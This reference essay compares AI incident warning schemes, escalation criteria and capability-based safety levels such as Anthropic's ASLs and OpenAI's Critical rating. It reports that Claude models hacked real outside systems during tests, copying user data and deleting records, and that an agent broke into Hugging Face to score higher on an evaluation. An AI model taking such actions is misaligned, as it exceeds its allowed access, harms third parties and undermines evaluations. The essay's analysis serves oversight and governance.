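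Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and verification. His classes and the Institute's levels only partly complement each other, because he limits his scheme to catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while most of the Institute's scale covers events well short of that. Someone would still have to decide which warning level justifies which class of response.

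### When to involve other countries

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, address the narrower question of whether an AI incident needs an international response. They reviewed the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (a law that requires developers of advanced AI to report certain incidents) and practice in fields such as health and finance. They cut 27 candidate criteria to eight, which an assessor works through in order.

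| Criterion | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Continue |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, has a dangerous model's weights leaked, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop a system? | Escalate immediately |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
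| 5 | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Escalate |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that requires international action? | Escalate |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was this a serious near miss that exposed a weakness others may share? | Alert |

Of the three possible outcomes, escalation mobilises an international response, an alert provides information or support, and discarding an incident means no international action. Criterion 6 can also produce an alert if the harm is spreading across borders but is reversible and does not require action abroad.

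Criterion 3 is the closest to an alarm. It resembles the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, without first assessing how bad the outbreak is. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that the time to intervene may be short and that no one organisation can see the whole path from the first event to the harm.

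The team tried the framework on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They escalated a state-backed espionage campaign that had used Anthropic's Claude against targets in several countries. They also escalated the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, though no single image would have justified escalation. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents led to an alert. They took no action on the reported use of AI by Israel's military to identify targets, treating it as a test of excluding military uses. This is puzzling because their second criterion does not exclude any field.

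Ten cases are too few to show how accurate the framework is, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. The exercise is better evidence of where existing rules would miss something. They identify three such design patterns:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only when it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer may notice the theft but has little chance of seeing what the thief does next.
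- **Judging each incident alone.** Manipulation and psychological harm may build up through many small events that would not individually cross a threshold.
- **Using legal terms as thresholds.** The EU's rules cover an "infringement" of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. This is hard to establish while an incident is still unfolding.

A later version of the paper adds a fourth pattern, that rules about events miss continuing conditions. For example, OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but there was no particular moment when an incident began.

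Better criteria would not solve all of this. Developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it, which is a good argument for mandatory reporting. But mandatory reporting would still miss some cases, such as a Russian influence campaign in the test that left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it instead.

### Grading the 2026 intrusions

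Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reported the first three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth, from January. In one incident, outside computers installed harmful software that a model had published. In another, a model copied a company's user data and deleted records.

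The grades that follow are this reference's own application of the two schemes, not judgements by their authors or by Anthropic.

On the Institute's scale, the four incidents taken alone merit Level 2. All of them involve unauthorised resource acquisition. They happened during tests, which suggests Level 1, but several findings on the same indicator are enough for Level 2. There is a reasonable case for Level 3 because the models attacked systems in real use, and the Institute does not specify whether a "production incident" depends on where the AI is running or where the damage occurs. Level 4 seems too high, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, although the measurable harm that occurred would be enough on the loosest reading of that level.

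Under the international framework, the intrusions lead to an alert and possibly an escalation. AI clearly caused them. None of the immediate triggers applies, because nobody got help with a weapon, no weights leaked, and Anthropic could have stopped the test runs, although it did not know it needed to. The harm to privacy and property looks "substantial", one step below the "severe" threshold.

Criterion 6 then depends on where the harm occurred. If the assessor confirms harm in two countries, the incidents warrant escalation, however modest the harm. If all the harm was in one country and has no lasting effects abroad, the assessor reaches criterion 8. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran that situation, the model usually continued, so a worse outcome was plausibly close. Other companies have disclosed similar incidents, which supports an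 alert because it means the weakness is not unique to Anthropic.

Criterion 4 is awkward to apply here. Incidents with a shared technical cause count as a pattern if they fall within about 30 days of each other, and similar behaviour in different models counts within about 90. The January intrusion came to light in August, when it was too old to link to a new incident under either limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related case with a different cause, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during a UK AI Security Institute test after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

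The grades could also have changed as Anthropic learned more. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and called the behaviour misaligned. An official setting an alert level in July would have had only the milder assessment.

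### One number for the public

The United States tried a single public alert level for terrorism from 2002 to 2011. The scale, called the Homeland Security Advisory System, had five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, while states, cities and companies could decide for themselves.

The system became something of a joke. The national level never fell to green or blue, so people got used to yellow and learned little from it. Announcements often gave few details about the threat or what people should do, although cities still had to pay for extra policing. The public also had reason to wonder whether politics influenced the level. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that other senior officials had pushed to raise it just before the 2004 presidential election, though it was not raised.

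In April 2011, the government replaced the colour-coded levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its alerts were "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert would describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, recommend precautions and expire on a stated date. There would be no alert when there was no such threat. In 2015, the government added bulletins for more general dangers, which the alerts did not cover.

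A public version of the Institute's scale could easily repeat the problem with the yellow alert level. The scale can no longer return to its lowest level, and old incidents count toward the current level indefinitely. A hospital manager also couldn't tell from "Level 3" which AI system to disconnect.

Supporters of graded alerts can fairly reply that the colours worked better when officials used them narrowly. In August 2004, officials raised the level to orange for financial institutions in and around New York and Washington. In August 2006, they used red for flights from Britain after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. In both cases, the people affected had specific things to do. Britain still publishes a national threat level, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that security staff use it to adjust their precautions. Verma also argues sensibly in the Institute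 for Security and Technology interview that policymakers need to know when to intervene but do not need to understand every technical detail.

This supports alerts for people with specific responsibilities more strongly than it supports a single alert level for everyone. After the 2026 intrusions, the most useful message to other AI developers would have been to check whether their supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet.

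## AI safety levels modelled on biosafety

The best-known levels in AI, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), are containment levels. Anthropic introduced them in 2023 and based them loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories take their biosafety levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. The manual is guidance rather than law, but many funders require laboratories to follow it.

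Laboratory staff choose a biosafety level by assessing the risks of both the agent and the work. For the agent, they consider how it infects people, how small a dose is enough, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. For the work, they consider whether it involves large volumes, needles, infected animals or anything that throws fine droplets into the air, since each makes an accident more likely or more serious. They also add precautions for unusual hazards and check that people are trained and the equipment works.

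| Level | Typical agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing and work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access; ventilated safety cabinets for work that may splash or create droplets |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
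| BSL-4 | Exotic agents that often kill and may have no treatment, such as Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated part of the building |

The same pathogen can require different biosafety levels for different work. During the covid pandemic, US guidance let laboratories test patients' samples at BSL-2 but called for BSL-3 to grow the virus. Neither requirement changed as infections rose and fell.

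### From microbes to models

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, adapted the idea of biosafety levels from microbes to AI models. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots available at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but offered little that a search engine did not. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

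Anthropic first describes a dangerous ability, which it calls a capability threshold. Its staff then test whether a model has that ability or is close to it. If they cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that was far enough below the existing thresholds. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment confirmed that the model did not need stronger ones.

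The analogy with biology is weakest at the testing stage. Microbiologists usually know a good deal about an agent before they handle it, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. If a model fails a capability test, that may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. Another difference is that government agencies wrote the biosafety manual, while Anthropic wrote its own levels, ran its own tests and judged the results.

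### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model meets the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 met this threshold, but the model contained more knowledge about such weapons than its predecessors, and the company could no longer clearly rule out that it did. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

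One set of measures was meant to stop people misusing the model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked material that could help with such weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find "jailbreaks", or ways around the safeguards. The other set, more than 100 security controls, protected the model's weights from theft. For example, staff needed a second person's approval for sensitive access, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

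Requiring developers to act when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is sensible, because it doesn't reward them for weak tests. But deciding whether a threshold can be ruled out takes judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research. In its running log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

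### What remains of the levels

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest, took effect on 8 July. The ladder of safety levels is mostly gone, and there is no ASL-4. Anthropic still uses "ASL" for the safeguards around its existing models and promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more capable models, it found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the development of novel biological weapons.

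A second, more important change concerns the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which the 2024 version had kept. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

The table compares DEFCON with ASLs as Anthropic now uses them.

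| | DEFCON | ASLs |
|---|---|---|
| What the level grades | How ready a military command is to fight | Which safeguards surround an AI model |
| What changes it | Leaders' judgement of a crisis | Tests and expert judgement of what a model can do |
| Who decides | Civilian and military leaders; sometimes a commander for their own units | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who report to the board and an oversight trust |
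| What people must do | Carry out prewritten plans, often within hours | Put safeguards in place and keep them there while the model is in use |
| Who hears about it | The commands concerned; the Pentagon does not publish the level | The public, through announcements and risk reports with some redactions |
| Whether it can fall | Yes, usually within days or weeks | In principle, if tests show that a model needs less; Anthropic now plans only to maintain or strengthen ASL-3 |

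### An emergency at the same level

If thieves copied the weights of a model under ASL-3, its level would stay the same because its capabilities would not have crossed a new threshold. But the classifiers run on Anthropic's systems and would not protect the stolen copy. Similarly, a laboratory's level does not rise from BSL-3 to BSL-4 when someone drops a flask. The staff leave, seal the room and follow a separate emergency plan.

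The situation can also get worse without any failure by the developer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attack methods or new software built around a model may call for stronger safeguards even when the model's capabilities have not changed. Claude's intrusions during the 2026 cybersecurity tests began with a wrongly connected test environment, which a capability threshold does not measure.

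Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included one small emergency procedure. When someone found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers. If they could not do so immediately, they would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. This procedure is the part of the scheme most like a DEFCON checklist, but it covers only one kind of failure at one company.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's similar scheme, the Preparedness Framework, has "Critical" as its highest level. In an update before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI said that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened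 targets from start to finish.

The April 2025 version of the framework called for safeguards on a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI also committed in it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

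OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the company's first Critical model and describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use. The highest rating on the scale changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI itself judged the protections sufficient.

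Outside evidence for the rating came on 1 December, when Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The paper describes Zero Energy as a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute considers the result consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models.

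The test does not show how easily a member of the public could do the same, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A capability rating should reflect what a model can do without its safeguards, because someone who steals or jailbreaks the model may be able to remove them.

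OpenAI's rating, which bound only OpenAI, did not change on 1 December and had no higher level to move to. Other organisations needed to know that attacks on well-defended networks had become cheap. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Warning systems exist to send that kind of message, but the advice came almost three months after the model's release.

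### A delay that no level required

On 30 November 2026, the day before those test results, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The first and largest stage of training would start in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security, and would use the time mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

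No ASL seems to have required it either. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This doesn't fit Amodei's description of American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must then match their precautions. Amodei did not invoke either rule and presented the company's steps as voluntary. Under a clarification from April 2026, Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit.

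Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also paused training because of an incident rather than a level. An AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to stop. Another company paused because its leaders wanted a higher standard, while the most prominent change of level led to a release.

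Leaders need this freedom, since no list of thresholds will cover everything, but outsiders cannot easily check a discretionary pause. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that such a public sham would probably bring out a whistleblower. Neither had evidence about what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

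Six weeks is also short by some critics' standards. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

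### Who sets the thresholds

A developer that writes its own thresholds can change them when they become inconvenient. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for slowing down.

Anthropic's change log records several changes that critics could cite as weakening its commitments. In 2024, the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one, because dangerous capabilities, it said, do not emerge in neat groups. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated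 ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It said the few employees able to steal a model added little to the particular risks that ASL-3 addressed. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic both benefited from the changes and judged whether they were justified.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked for this problem across the industry in December 2025. They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

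| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most kept discretion over important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

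The percentages measure what companies had written down, which may be more or less than what they do, and assigning them required subjective judgement. The benchmark came from SaferAI's own earlier work. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it does not apply to the current version. The 54% figure is the most informative, because it shows that companies could have promised much more using only commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

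Anthropic's main reply is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company also argues that detailed requirements go out of date quickly. It has added some outside checks, including letting its oversight trust order an external review of its risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that it was better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own safety policies.

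Competition is a fair reason for a company not to bind itself alone, but a poor reason to let companies set the thresholds. Anthropic does not use it to justify that, and its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Laws have only partly taken these decisions away from companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

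### Joining the levels to an emergency system

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect capability thresholds to a government's emergency plans. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, the government added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan.

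Frontier safety frameworks would be used in the first two phases. For prevention, a developer would announce how it will test its models, which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what safeguards would follow. For monitoring, it would run those tests at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make the frameworks and tests compulsory, which would partly answer the objection to voluntary promises.

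A possible template already exists in China. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work proceeds. If a model crosses a "red line", its further development or release can be restricted.

Zhang and colleagues describe the regular tests as a real-time indicator of catastrophic risk, which seems too generous. Periodic tests would miss a theft or an escape that happened between them, so a government would also need incident reports and other intelligence. A crossed red line would still be a useful early warning, because officials could prepare before any harm occurred.

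The later phases need different tools. China's guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into four levels of severity and recommend steps for response and recovery. Unlike the yellow and red lines, which apply to what a model can do, these levels apply to incidents that have already happened. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes and leave emergency measures, the equivalent of fire escapes, to other parts of the system.
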